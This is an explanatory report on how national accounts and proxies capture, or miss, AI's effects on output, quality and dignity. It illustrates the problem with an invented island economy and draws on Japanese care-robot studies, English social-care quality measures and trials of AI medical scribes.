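# Measuring AI's effects on productivity and employment when output is hard to value

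## How output and productivity are measured, and what is left out

Economists judge a new technology's economic effects mainly from official figures on how much the economy produces and how many hours people work to produce it. These figures capture only part of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Statistical offices count most goods and services at the price buyers pay, and much of what governments provide at the cost of providing it. AI may also change things that nobody sells separately, such as how well a nursing home looks after its residents or how long a family spends on paperwork. Some of these changes are gains and others are losses, and there is no reason to assume that they are large.

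The main measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, mostly at market prices. National statisticians compile it by common rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the United Nations and other international bodies last revised in 2025. An invented island with three producers can show how the rules work and what they leave out.

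### A small economy in numbers

The island's farm grows food worth 400,000 crowns a year. Households buy 300,000 crowns' worth and a private care home buys the rest. The care home provides 1,000 weeks of care at 300 crowns a week. A state school is free to its pupils and costs 200,000 crowns to run, all of it salaries.

| Producer | Output (crowns) | Bought in and used up | Value added | Hours worked |
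|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Care home | 300,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| School | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 900,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 | 40,000 |

Value added is a producer's output minus the goods and services it buys and uses up. The three producers' value added sums to 800,000 crowns, which is the island's GDP. Final purchases add up to the same total: 300,000 for food, 300,000 for care and 200,000 for schooling. The care home's food is not counted separately because the fee for care already covers it. Labour productivity, or real output per hour worked, is 800,000 crowns divided by 40,000 hours, which is 20 crowns an hour.

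Over the next year, the farm imports a harvester and grows more food with the same staff. Because the harvester was made abroad, buying it adds nothing to the island's own production. Spending on the island's output rises by 9.2 per cent to 873,600 crowns, but prices and salaries have gone up by 5 per cent. To measure the change in the volume of output, statisticians divide spending by a price index called a deflator. Dividing 873,600 by 1.05 gives 832,000 crowns at the first year's prices. Real GDP has therefore grown by 4 per cent and, since hours have not changed, so has labour productivity.

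Some of that growth came from the harvester. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that measured labour and capital do not explain, and economists calculate it by weighting the growth of each input by its share of income. If wages make up 70 per cent of the island's income and the return on capital 30 per cent, and the capital stock grew by 5 per cent, then:

TFP growth = 4 − (0.7 × 0) − (0.3 × 5) = 2.5 per cent

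Better seed, better software, good weather and mistakes in the other figures all end up in the 2.5 per cent, and nothing in it distinguishes one cause from another. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) give the example of Qantas, an airline that uses AI to plan routes that burn less fuel. The national accounts typically record this kind of saving as TFP, with nothing to connect it to AI.

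Value added is especially sensitive to error because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If statisticians overstate the volume of the care home's output by 3 per cent, or 9,000 crowns, they overstate its value added by 4.5 per cent. The United Nations therefore advises compilers, in its draft guidance on prices and volumes for the 2025 SNA, to check growth in value added against growth in output and inputs.

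### A better service at the same price

In another case, GDP again starts at its first-year level of 800,000 crowns. The care home installs software that detects falls at night, so staff no longer wake residents every two hours to check on them. The fee stays at 300 crowns. Statisticians see 1,000 weeks of care at the old price and record no change.

Quality adjustment corrects this by counting an improvement in a product as more output, usually by recording a lower price. Suppose statisticians could establish that the new care is worth 330 crowns a week at the old prices. A fee of 300 would then count as a 9 per cent price cut, the care home's real output would be 330,000 crowns, and GDP would be 830,000, a rise of 3.75 per cent.

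The same omission can make a service look more productive when it gets worse. If the home uses software to replace evening visits by staff, cuts 1,000 hours and keeps its fee the same, GDP stays at 800,000 crowns and labour productivity rises by 2.6 per cent, even though the residents are getting less for their money.

Statistical offices do adjust for quality where they can. The draft SNA chapter on digital products, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, recommends hedonic regression, a method that estimates how much of a product's price goes with each of its characteristics. It suits products with stable features that an outsider can list. Coyle and Poquiz point out that statisticians apply such methods more often to goods like cars than to services, and see virtually no official work on service improvements of the kind AI brings. (AI's own price, for a product whose quality changes within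 months, is a hard case in itself.)

### A free service and consumer surplus

Suppose the island also has a translator, who sells a year's help with foreign letters for 40 crowns. Sixty people buy it, which adds 2,400 crowns to GDP. Then a foreign company offers an equally good AI assistant for free, and everyone switches. GDP falls from 802,400 to 800,000 crowns, unless the islanders spend the money they save on something else the island produces.

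Accountants value a commercial company's output at what it sells for. For a free product that is zero, but the company has to recover its costs somewhere, through advertising or a paid version. The United Nations therefore holds that the accounts do not understate such a company's total output, though they have no entry for the household's use of the free product. When a free product directly replaces a paid one, statisticians can in principle record a fall in prices. The islanders' old basket of purchases, for example, now costs 600,000 crowns instead of 602,400, or 0.4 per cent less. For a free product that replaces nothing anyone paid for, the draft chapter rules out an adjustment because the assumptions would be too hard to justify. That leaves out a lot of use, since Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from May 2025 showing that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had about 15.5 million paying subscribers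 among an estimated 400 million weekly users, or roughly 4 per cent.

To value what the users get, economists turn to consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay for it. Line up the island's 100 possible customers by the most each would pay for a year of translation. The keenest would pay 100 crowns, the next 99, and so on down to nearly nothing. That line is a demand curve: at a price P, the number of buyers is 100 − P. At 40 crowns, 60 people buy. The keenest of them gains 60 crowns and the last gains nothing, so the surplus is the triangle between the curve and the price:

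½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800 crowns

At a price of zero, all 100 people use the service, and the triangle grows to ½ × 100 × 100, or 5,000 crowns. The users have gained 3,200 crowns in a year when measured GDP fell.

Only 800 of the 3,200 crowns, the benefit to the 40 new users, is a net gain to the island until the translator finds other work. The other 2,400 is money that the first 60 users no longer pay the translator, who has lost that much income. Large estimates of consumer surplus from free services may likewise include income that sellers have lost. They also rest on a demand curve that nobody can observe when there has never been a price, so researchers estimate it by other means, such as choice experiments.

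### Unpaid work at home

Household production is unpaid work at home that yields a service someone could have been paid for. Suppose 50 island families each spend 400 hours a year looking after an elderly parent. Their 20,000 hours are twice what the care home's staff work, but they add nothing to GDP. If one family instead pays for 50 weeks in the care home, GDP rises by 15,000 crowns, even though the parent was already receiving care.

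Some statistical offices publish supplementary accounts that value this work, commonly at replacement cost, which is the hours worked multiplied by what a paid worker would charge per hour. At 12 crowns an hour, the island's family care comes to 240,000 crowns, equal to 30 per cent of GDP. If an AI assistant that handled prescriptions, appointments and forms let the families do everything they did before in half the time, replacement cost would drop to 120,000 crowns. The supplementary account would then show household output halving, even though the parents were as well looked after as before and their children had 10,000 more free hours. Coyle and Poquiz point out that these accounts treat human labour as the main source of household output, an assumption that fails once machines do a large share of the work.

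### A public service valued at cost

Non-market output consists of services, such as state schooling, that a government or charity supplies free or nearly free. Because there are no sales to add up, statisticians often value this output at its cost of production. The simplest way to measure its volume is to value this year's inputs at last year's pay and prices.

Suppose the island's school starts to use marking software that costs it nothing, and teachers' hours fall from 10,000 to 9,000. The pupils learn as much as before. At 20 crowns an hour, the school's measured output falls from 200,000 to 180,000 crowns, which reduces GDP to 780,000. Output per hour is still 20 crowns (180,000 divided by 9,000). It would be 20 crowns for any number of hours, because measured output is the number of hours multiplied by 20 crowns.

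When a school's output is measured by its inputs, including capital, output growth equals the weighted growth of those inputs by construction. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the difference between the two, so it is zero whatever happens in the classroom. Output per hour can still rise if the school buys more computers per teacher, but the increase reflects spending on computers, not what pupils gain from them.

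For services to individuals, particularly health and education, the United Nations recommends a better method, which is to count the services themselves, weight them by cost and adjust them for quality. If statisticians count pupils taught, the school's output stays at 200,000 crowns and its productivity rises by 11 per cent, to 22.2 crowns an hour. Without the quality adjustment, a school that used the software to teach the same pupils badly in fewer hours would show the same 11 per cent rise. The draft guidance therefore tells compilers to test such indicators for a substantial period with experts in the field, and suggests using inputs until the results are satisfactory. Inputs remain the usual method for defence and other collective services, whose output is difficult even to define.

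### Why GDP measures production and not welfare

GDP grew out of a request for planning data. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette obtained a Senate resolution in 1932 ordering estimates of national income. A lack of figures had hampered economic planning in the First World War, and La Follette wanted to know where federal spending would do the most good in the Depression. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, and the tables in the resulting report, the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), already show the boundaries described above. They include the earnings of paid domestic servants and represent government by its staff, their pay and the interest on its debt.

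Kuznets warned in the same report that readers could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from a measure of its income. *Origins of National Income*, from Policy Research in Macroeconomics, recounts that he also worried about the false precision of a single total and how people would use it. Seventy-five years later, a commission set up by the French president Nicolas Sarkozy and led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi reached a similar view. Its 2009 report kept GDP as a measure of market production but urged statisticians to shift their emphasis towards people's well-being: household income and consumption, health, the use of time, and how unequally people share in all of these. The United Nations notes that people still widely use GDP as an indicator of living standards, although compilers routinely advise them of its limits.

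GDP is still a useful measure of production. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue needs to know what people on the island earn and spend, and knowing about the 5,000 crowns of consumer surplus wouldn't improve its forecast.

### Dignity-related gains

A dignity-related gain is an improvement in respect, privacy, independence or freedom from degrading treatment. It may go to the person served or to the worker. A care-home resident gains dignity if she can reach the toilet without waiting for two strangers to lift her, but she may lose some if a camera is placed over her bed. A call-centre employee benefits in the same way when he no longer has to listen to abuse, but is worse off if software times his every pause.

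A care home charges a single fee for bed, meals, nursing and courtesy, so the fee does not show how much the courtesy is worth. Often a relative, an insurer or the state pays the fee and does not experience how staff treat the resident. A frail resident cannot easily move out if staff stop knocking before they enter, so the home is under less pressure to lower its fee than a seller whose dissatisfied customers can leave.

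Wages might be expected to reflect working conditions better, since economists think that an unpleasant job has to pay more than a pleasant one requiring the same skill. Wages adjust this way only where workers know the conditions beforehand and could take another job. Even then, better conditions can lower GDP. If the island's teachers accept 19 crowns an hour instead of 20 because software has relieved them of the dullest marking, the school costs 190,000 crowns instead of 200,000, and GDP at current prices falls by 10,000. Philipp Lepenies describes, in *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences* (Columbia University Press), how Kuznets extended the idea of income to the satisfaction people draw from their own economic activity, then settled for income received and consumed because nobody could measure that satisfaction.

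### Proxies

Where there is no usable price, economists look for a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they cannot measure directly. For the care home's night-time software, the obvious proxies are outcomes such as falls, hospital admissions and hours of sleep. These come closest to what residents care about, but many things besides the software affect them. The United Nations makes this point about health in general, which housing, sanitation and smoking may together affect far more than medical services do. A drop in admissions is therefore weak evidence that the software worked unless there is a comparable home without it.

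Time is easier to record, and Coyle and Poquiz would like statistical offices to collect much more data on it through time-use surveys and the timestamps that digital tools record. The value of an hour saved depends on how it is used. If night staff in a care home spend it sitting with a resident who cannot sleep, the resident benefits. If the manager shortens the shift instead, the home's costs fall and the staff may lose pay.

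Researchers can also ask people what they would pay for a service, or the smallest payment they would take to give it up (their willingness to accept, or WTA). The sums people say they would pay depend on how much money they have, and a resident with advanced dementia may not be able to answer. People's behavior can be more convincing evidence. If fewer care workers resign after the software is introduced, the job has probably improved compared with the alternatives, although a recession that made the alternatives worse would also reduce resignations.

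Counts of activity are the easiest proxy to collect but the least closely related to value. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for reforming US statistics, recommends an index of AI use by industry and region, based on the tokens (small chunks of text that a model processes) that AI companies already count. Such an index would be quick to compile and would place no burden on the businesses using AI. But it would be higher for a model that needs three attempts to write a letter than for one that gets it right the first time.

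### What the 2025 System of National Accounts changes

The United Nations states that the 2025 revision keeps the theoretical framework of its 2008 predecessor, so the island's GDP would still omit everything described above. The revision does make AI easier to see. Under the draft text of *Digitalisation*, AI systems count as a special type of software, and countries should report investment in them on a separate line if possible. Data that a business produces for its own use count as an asset, usually valued at cost, if the business uses them in production for more than a year.

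The treatment of data shows how a change of rules can change GDP even when nobody does anything differently. Suppose the farm's staff spend 8,000 crowns' worth of their time each year compiling soil records that stay useful for a decade. The old rules counted that time only as a cost of growing food. The new rules also count it as investment, which raises the island's GDP by 1 per cent, to 808,000 crowns. For the United States, José Bayoán Santiago Calderón of the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in *Toward Economics Statistics On* that counting such data as an asset raises average growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year.

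Under the draft, statisticians record no new investment when an AI program improves with use, but they may assume that the program lasts longer. Free online services and unpaid work stay outside GDP, but the United Nations (2025) encourages countries to publish extended accounts beside it, including accounts for unpaid household services. Statisticians would value free platforms in the extended account at the cost of supplying them, which may be far from what they are worth to users.

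Coyle and Poquiz consider the separate line for AI useful but think the hard questions are still open. Cost is a poor guide to the value of a jingle or a piece of software that a user can generate for almost nothing, and market prices are no easier to apply when it is unclear what counts as one unit of a song. Valuing training data is circular, because the same data become more valuable as the models that use them improve. Statisticians also cannot track AI services from one industry to another, because surveys group them with other software. In two British surveys from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of responding firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys generally do not measure how much firms use it or what they spend on it.

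Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI could reduce measured output while making people better off. If a patient gets accurate advice from a chatbot and skips a paid consultation, the patient is just as healthy but GDP is lower. The economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this output-saving technical change, and the island's translator is another example. Coyle and Poquiz acknowledge that AI's wider effects on the economy may eventually raise total output. They identify gaps in measurement and suggest indicators for them, but do not estimate the size of any gap.

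Brookings covers much of the same ground for the United States, including the early stage of adoption in which businesses book AI spending as a running cost and look less productive than they are (the productivity J-curve). It gives more space to uncounted losses: weaker cybersecurity, lost privacy, and the income that writers and artists lose when companies train models on their work without paying. The evidence there is thin as well. The only figure is a correlation that is not specific to AI: companies with many unresolved security weaknesses earned stock-market returns about 0.33 per cent a month below those of more secure companies. GDP does not show how large such losses are, and can even rise with them. When a household pays someone to clean up after an online fraud, the payment adds to GDP because it buys a final service.

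## Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

The Japanese government sets the fees that nursing homes charge, so the homes are in much the same position as the island's care home, which charged 300 crowns a week whether or not its residents slept well. Since 2015 the government has also helped nursing homes buy robots, and economists have surveyed hundreds of homes to find out how staff and residents fared.

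### A fixed fee and a full building

Public insurance has paid for long-term care in Japan since 2000. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robots and labor in the service sector* that prices are uniform across homes and that the homes in this part of the system are non-profit by law. The homes compete on location, convenience and perceived quality.

Japanese law requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Most homes employ far more. Custodial homes, where people usually live until they die, average 1.2 residents per care worker or nurse. The average home could therefore cut staff after adopting robots without breaking the law, but homes usually struggle to find enough staff. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, barely above the average minimum wage of 902 yen, and the ratio of job offers to applicants was about twice the national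 average. Officials expect Japan to be short 570,000 care workers by 2040.

A home whose bed sensors prevent pressure ulcers (sores from lying too long in one position) cannot charge more for the better care, because its fee is fixed. It also cannot take in many more people, because custodial homes are about 97 per cent full. In an ordinary market, statisticians could check whether better homes charge more than worse ones, but here the price is uniform.

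The economists Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston report in a Cato Institute research brief that nursing homes with more monitoring and transfer robots had longer waiting lists. Long waiting lists are weak evidence of quality, since families may also join a list because the home is nearby.

Japanese ministries count a machine as a care robot if it senses, makes a decision and acts physically in response. Transfer robots help staff lift residents, for example from bed to wheelchair, and some are worn on the worker's body. Mobility robots help residents move about, use the toilet and bathe. Monitoring robots, typically video devices or sensor pads in the bed, alert staff when a resident has got up or fallen. In 2017, 26 per cent of the homes surveyed had a care robot. Monitoring robots were in 15 per cent of homes, transfer robots in 8 per cent and mobility robots in 5 per cent.

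### The surveys of 2020 and 2022

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed homes in early 2020 and again in 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, published in *Labour Economics* in January 2025. According to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*, 265 homes answered both times. Managers reported which robots they had, what share of particular tasks the robots did, how many people they employed and how residents were doing.

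Homes with more robots had slightly more staff. In the Cato Institute brief, a 10 per cent increase in robots was associated with 0.24 per cent more employees and about 0.3 per cent more caregivers. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3 per cent more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. Departures fell as homes added robots, mainly among non-regular staff, who often work part-time on flexible contracts with fewer benefits.

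Residents in homes with more robots had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. The brief gives only the direction of these changes. ITIF, a US think tank, summarised the working paper in *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), which reports a 26 per cent reduction in pressure ulcers and a 7 per cent reduction in night-time falls. It also reports a 2 per cent rise in productivity and revenue and a 3 per cent drop in full-time care workers. Without the starting rate of ulcers, we can't tell how many residents were spared them.

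Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls. This may be consistent with the drop in falls at night, when most residents are in bed and a sensor can summon help. The researchers suggest that frail people can get into difficulty when they use new equipment to move around more.

Eggleston and Iizuka, writing with Lee and Ellie Xi in 2026, describe the results of the two surveys as correlational, so the results do not show how much of the improvement the robots caused. The surveys also straddled the pandemic, which the researchers controlled for but which changed much about how nursing homes ran. More staff could account for some of the improvement. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, based on surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes between 2020 and 2024, links more staff per resident to fewer pressure ulcers, which makes sense because someone has to turn residents over. It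 finds no link between staffing and the use of restraints, so the decline in restraints probably has another explanation. Sensors may make staff less afraid to leave residents untied, but the surveys cannot establish that.

### Using subsidies to look for cause and effect

In 2017, 68 per cent of nursing homes with robots had a human resources manager, compared with 58 per cent of those without. Homes with robots were also more likely to be raising wages to keep their staff. If homes with robots employ more people, the reason may therefore be good management rather than the robots.

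To get around this, Eggleston and colleagues looked for an instrumental variable, meaning something that encouraged homes to adopt robots but had no other connection with staffing. They used the number of robots that each of Japan's 47 prefectures planned to subsidise in 2017, divided by the number of nursing homes there. This ratio ranged from zero to 1.16 robots per home. Prefectures that offered the subsidy typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000).

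The calculation has two steps. Among the 857 homes in the study, one more planned robot per home raised the share of homes with a robot by about 43 percentage points. The published estimates imply that it also raised the number of care workers by about 12 per cent. If the subsidy affected staffing only through robots, the homes that adopted because of it must account for the whole increase:

0.12 ÷ 0.43 = 0.28, or about 28 per cent more care workers per adopting home

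The table shows these estimates alongside a simple comparison of homes with and without robots. Both adjust for the homes' size, residents, equipment and management.

| Outcome in 2017 | Simple comparison | Estimate using subsidies | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers (%) | +4 | +28 | +13 to +42 |
| Nurses (%) | +7 | +39 | +14 to +63 |
| Regular care workers (%) | +3 | −8 | −32 to +16 |
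| Non-regular care workers (%) | +8 | +106 | +73 to +139 |
| Manager says keeping staff is a problem (percentage points) | −2 | −26 | −50 to −2 |
| Revenue growth (percentage points) | −1.1 | −4.4 | −12.1 to +3.4 |

All the growth in staff came from non-regular jobs. The ranges are wide, and some central estimates are hard to believe. Only about a third of managers said they had trouble keeping staff to begin with, so a drop of 26 percentage points would nearly eliminate the problem. The staff percentages are also approximations from a logarithmic scale, and they understate large increases. With an exact conversion, the estimated number of non-regular care workers almost triples.

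The paper's explanation for the gap between the two columns is that homes that struggle to hire may be the ones that turn to robots, which would make robots look less helpful than they are in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but a flawed instrument could produce the same gap.

The method works only if the subsidies changed who bought robots, which they clearly did. Prefectures with bigger plans must also not have differed in other ways that affect staffing, and the authors found no noticeable differences when they compared local labour markets. Finally, the subsidies must not have affected staffing by any other route. This is an obvious danger because the same central fund also paid for recruiting care workers and improving buildings, so the authors control for both.

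A harder problem is how prefectures arrived at their numbers, which Eggleston and colleagues describe in the appendix to their May 2026 working paper. Municipalities began by asking nursing homes about their plans for robots. A home that was about to expand might have asked for robots and hired staff in the same year, in which case the planned number would partly reflect the homes' own intentions. Eggleston and colleagues think the process supports their method, because the central government reviews the plans and then gives each prefecture a lump sum for many purposes, but it still seems to be the weakest part of the method.

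The result also comes from a single year, 2017. The same analysis did not work for 2016 or 2018 because the subsidies predicted adoption too weakly in those years. The result also applies only to homes that bought robots because of the subsidy, which may differ from homes that would have bought them anyway.

Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account from the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, makes stronger claims than the paper. It says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the effects on the workforce, whereas they write that their strategy suggests causal effects. The headline's claim about quality goes even further beyond the evidence, because the 2017 survey largely left out quality of care. The researchers infer from the higher number of nurses and easier retention that quality probably did not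 suffer. The evidence on restraints, ulcers and falls all comes from the later surveys and shows only associations.

The 2017 survey also did not record hours. A home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would show more staff but provide the same amount of care. If revenue stays the same and the number of employees rises by 26 per cent (the study's estimate for all staff), revenue per employee falls by about a fifth, but revenue per hour might not fall at all.

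### Why nurses' pay fell

In the first version of the subsidy study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) also estimated that robots cut the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22 per cent. The simple comparison showed a difference of only about 1 per cent, which could easily be chance. For care workers the estimated fall was small and also indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because their pay was already close to the legal minimum.

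The study interprets nurses' lower pay as a sign that their work had become lighter. Economists call the extra pay for unpleasant work a compensating wage differential. If nurses no longer have to walk the corridors all night checking on sleeping residents, a home can fill the post for less. The fall in pay would then measure how much nurses value the lighter work, an improvement that rarely has a price. The typical nurse in the survey earned about 330,000 yen a month, so the fall would put the value of lighter nights at about 70,000 yen a month.

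That figure is valid only if nurses worked the same hours as before, and the survey recorded monthly pay without hours. A nurse who does fewer night shifts earns less because she works less. The paper mentions this possibility, along with a move to part-time regular contracts that the Japanese Nursing Association has encouraged. It also says it is unclear whether the lighter workload made up for the lost pay.

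Nurses may instead have lost bargaining power. A home that can watch its residents through sensors depends less on any particular experienced nurse and may find it easier to cover shifts with people on flexible contracts. If so, employers kept part of the savings from the robots, and the lower wage is a loss to nurses with no offsetting gain. Three findings fit this reading. All the new jobs were non-regular, the share of revenue going to wages fell by 7.7 percentage points, and managers' pay rose by an estimated 18 per cent, although that rise could be chance.

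However, managers had less trouble keeping staff, which suggests that workers did not feel cheated, since they would have had plenty of other care jobs to go to. But the retention question covered the home's workers generally, most of whom are not nurses. The fall in the wage share is also inconclusive. If revenue held steady, a smaller wage bill was spread over more people, so average pay must have dropped sharply. Shorter hours could explain that drop even if work had not become lighter and workers' bargaining power had not weakened. Distinguishing between these three explanations would require data on hours, night-shift allowances and nurses' resignations.

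The August 2026 version does not report the wage estimate among its results. In the May appendix, the authors still conjecture that nurses in homes with robots earned less because they worked fewer night hours. This makes the finding a poor basis for valuing better working conditions.

More direct evidence of relief depends on whom researchers ask. In a survey of more than 700 managers in January 2020, 72 per cent agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey of workers who had used the robots, only 42 per cent said that they reduced psychological burden. Itoh and co-workers (2022) followed caregivers for eight weeks and concluded that sensors tracking residents' sleep might not be associated with a lower mental burden. The evidence on lifting is stronger, but it also comes from managers rather than caregivers. Over 85 per cent of managers agreed that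 transfer robots reduce physical strain.

### Restraints, ulcers and falls as proxies for dignity

Of the three outcomes in the 2020 and 2022 surveys, restraint use comes closest to measuring dignity. Tying someone to a bed or chair takes away their freedom whatever the medical reason, and a home can count its use. But the count misses milder forms of control. A resident is not counted as restrained if a bed sensor sounds each time she sits up and a worker comes to tell her to lie down again, even though she is not free to get up.

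Pressure ulcers are painful and often preventable, so a drop in their rate is good news. But the rate mainly measures physical care, and a home could turn its residents every two hours without talking to them.

Falls are the hardest outcome to interpret. A resident who spends the day strapped into a wheelchair rarely falls. With a mobility robot, she may gain some independence and privacy by walking to the toilet alone, but she may also fall and break a hip. More falls among people with mobility robots could therefore mean that the machines are dangerous, that residents are moving more, or both. A fall rate is more informative alongside a measure of how much residents move. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions*, a study of a transfer device called Resyone, uses one such measure, life space, which is how far from bed a person gets in daily life. It found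 that some uses of the device could extend life space even for residents with severe care needs.

None of these measures captures a loss of privacy. A camera in a bedroom may prevent a fall and reduce the use of restraints, improving every available measure, even though the resident dislikes being watched when she undresses. Monitoring could also increase privacy, if a pad under the mattress replaces a stranger opening the door several times a night. The two devices affect privacy differently, but the surveys count both as monitoring robots.

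Human contact presents a similar problem. In the government survey, 32 per cent of workers said that monitoring robots reduced the number of visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits are probably better for residents who are asleep, but those who are awake and lonely may miss the company. Lee and colleagues found that as robots took over more tasks, staff shifted their effort towards "human touch" care, but managers' reports of how staff divide their work cannot show whether residents noticed.

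Some researchers have tried to observe contact directly. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a case study in a nursing home, used a caregiver's gaze to measure how long the caregiver and resident communicated. Earlier work by the same researchers found that caregivers spoke to residents more often, and that both smiled more, after long-term use of transfer equipment. These measures are closer to what matters than a count of visits, but they are slow to collect and cover very few people. The research also concerns lifting equipment, which keeps the worker in the room, so it offers little reassurance about sensors that let the worker stay away.

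### Scoring dignity in England

Another approach is to ask the people receiving care. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), developed by the British research unit PSSRU, is a set of questions about the parts of life that care is supposed to improve. It covers eight attributes: control over daily life, personal cleanliness and comfort, food and drink, safety, social contact, how people spend their time, the state of their accommodation, and dignity. For dignity, people choose a statement about how the way others help and treat them affects their feelings about themselves, ranging from feeling better to feeling completely undermined.

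PSSRU points out that the usual indicators for adjusting health output, such as survival rates and waiting times, do not suit social care. A home can provide good care to a resident who will never recover. Yang, Forder and Nizalova (2016) therefore proposed adjusting care home output with ASCOT indicators from England's annual survey of people who use publicly funded care.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) now makes an adjustment of this kind, with quality figures going back to the year ending March 2012. It counts publicly funded care much as the United Nations recommends, then adjusts the total for changes in care-related quality of life. For care homes, it first predicts residents' quality-of-life score from their characteristics. If the predicted score drops because residents have become frailer, but the actual score holds steady, the ONS records an improvement in care.

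Adjusting for quality can turn a rise in output into a fall. In the year ending March 2021, the quantity of care rose by 2.6 per cent, but output fell by 0.4 per cent after the adjustment, which implies that quality fell by about 3 per cent. Productivity fell by 10.2 per cent with the adjustment and by 7.5 per cent without it, so most of the fall came from the extra cost of the pandemic. The quality figure was less reliable than usual because only 18 councils took part in the survey, instead of the normal 151.

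If English homes installed cameras and residents felt degraded by them, this method could in principle record lower output, unlike a measure based on fees or ulcer counts. In practice the signal would be faint, because ASCOT has no separate attribute for privacy and residents' objections would have to show up in answers about dignity or control. The ONS release gives the quality adjustment as one figure, which doesn't show whether dignity improved or got worse, since better meals could offset worse treatment.

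The people most exposed to monitoring are also the least able to answer survey questions about their care. The ONS acknowledges concerns about the survey's accuracy because carers may help respondents complete it. A resident may therefore be rating her treatment with help from someone who provides it. For many services outside care homes, the ONS has had no activity data since the year ending March 2015. It sets their output equal to inputs, which hides any time saved, as at the island's school.

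Even the basic trend in adult social care productivity is uncertain. *AI in Adult Social Care (2025)*, a Productivity Institute paper on England, says productivity has been falling for over a decade and is still below its pre-pandemic level. *Managing demand and productivity* (Farias Arias, 2025) cites ONS figures for the whole United Kingdom in which productivity rose by 4.1 per cent between 2019 and 2022. Differences in coverage, period or method may explain the gap. But the gap is larger than the 3 per cent fall in quality that the ONS recorded in the first year of the pandemic, and the effect of a few thousand bed sensors would be far smaller than either.

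## AI note-taking for doctors

A Japanese nursing home earns the same fee however well it looks after a resident, but an American doctor's fee for a visit depends on how complex the visit was. The main evidence of that complexity is the doctor's own note, so software that writes the note can change what a clinic earns even if the visit itself is no different.

An ambient AI scribe uses a device, usually a phone, to record the conversation between doctor and patient, then converts the speech to text and drafts a structured note. The doctor checks, corrects and signs the draft. Without a scribe, doctors type during the visit or write from memory afterwards. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues report in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026) that this note-writing takes an average of 2.3 hours for every eight hours of patient care. The share of clinicians using AI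 for notes or billing codes rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026, according to surveys cited in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

### How clinics count a doctor's work

The simplest measure is the number of visits, but it counts a visit for a sore throat the same as one for heart failure. US clinics therefore also use billing codes. Office visits by existing patients have five levels, from 99211 for the simplest to 99215 for the most complex. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* explains that since 2021 the level has depended on how difficult the medical decisions were or how long the visit took.

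Each billing code has a value in relative value units (RVUs), a common scale for comparing medical services. Work RVUs are the part of that value that covers the doctor's own effort. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, give 1.30 work RVUs for a level 3 visit of about 15 minutes and 2.80 for a level 5 visit of about 45 minutes. Doctors typically receive a salary plus a bonus that depends largely on their work RVUs, so the choice of code affects their pay as well as the clinic's income.

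To calculate real GDP, statisticians take what patients and insurers pay the clinic and adjust it for price changes. Neither GDP nor the count of relative value units (RVUs) measures whether the doctor was exhausted at the end of the day or whether the note was accurate.

### Two randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no AI scribe for two months. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors with Nabla cut their average writing time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got faster, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so only about 23 of the 41 seconds saved can be credited to Nabla.

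The doctors also filled in questionnaires. The Mini-Z covers burnout, stress and the working environment on a scale from 10 to 50, and higher scores are better. Lower scores are better on the other two scales, task load (0 to 400) and work exhaustion (0 to 4).

| Change relative to the control group (95 per cent range) | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time per note (%) | −1.7 (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5 (−17.2 to −1.8) |
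| Mini-Z | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

The DAX group saved almost no time but reported at least as much relief as the Nabla group. Doctors in both groups used the software in only about a third of their visits, which probably lowered the average time savings. The researchers want larger trials to confirm the questionnaire results.

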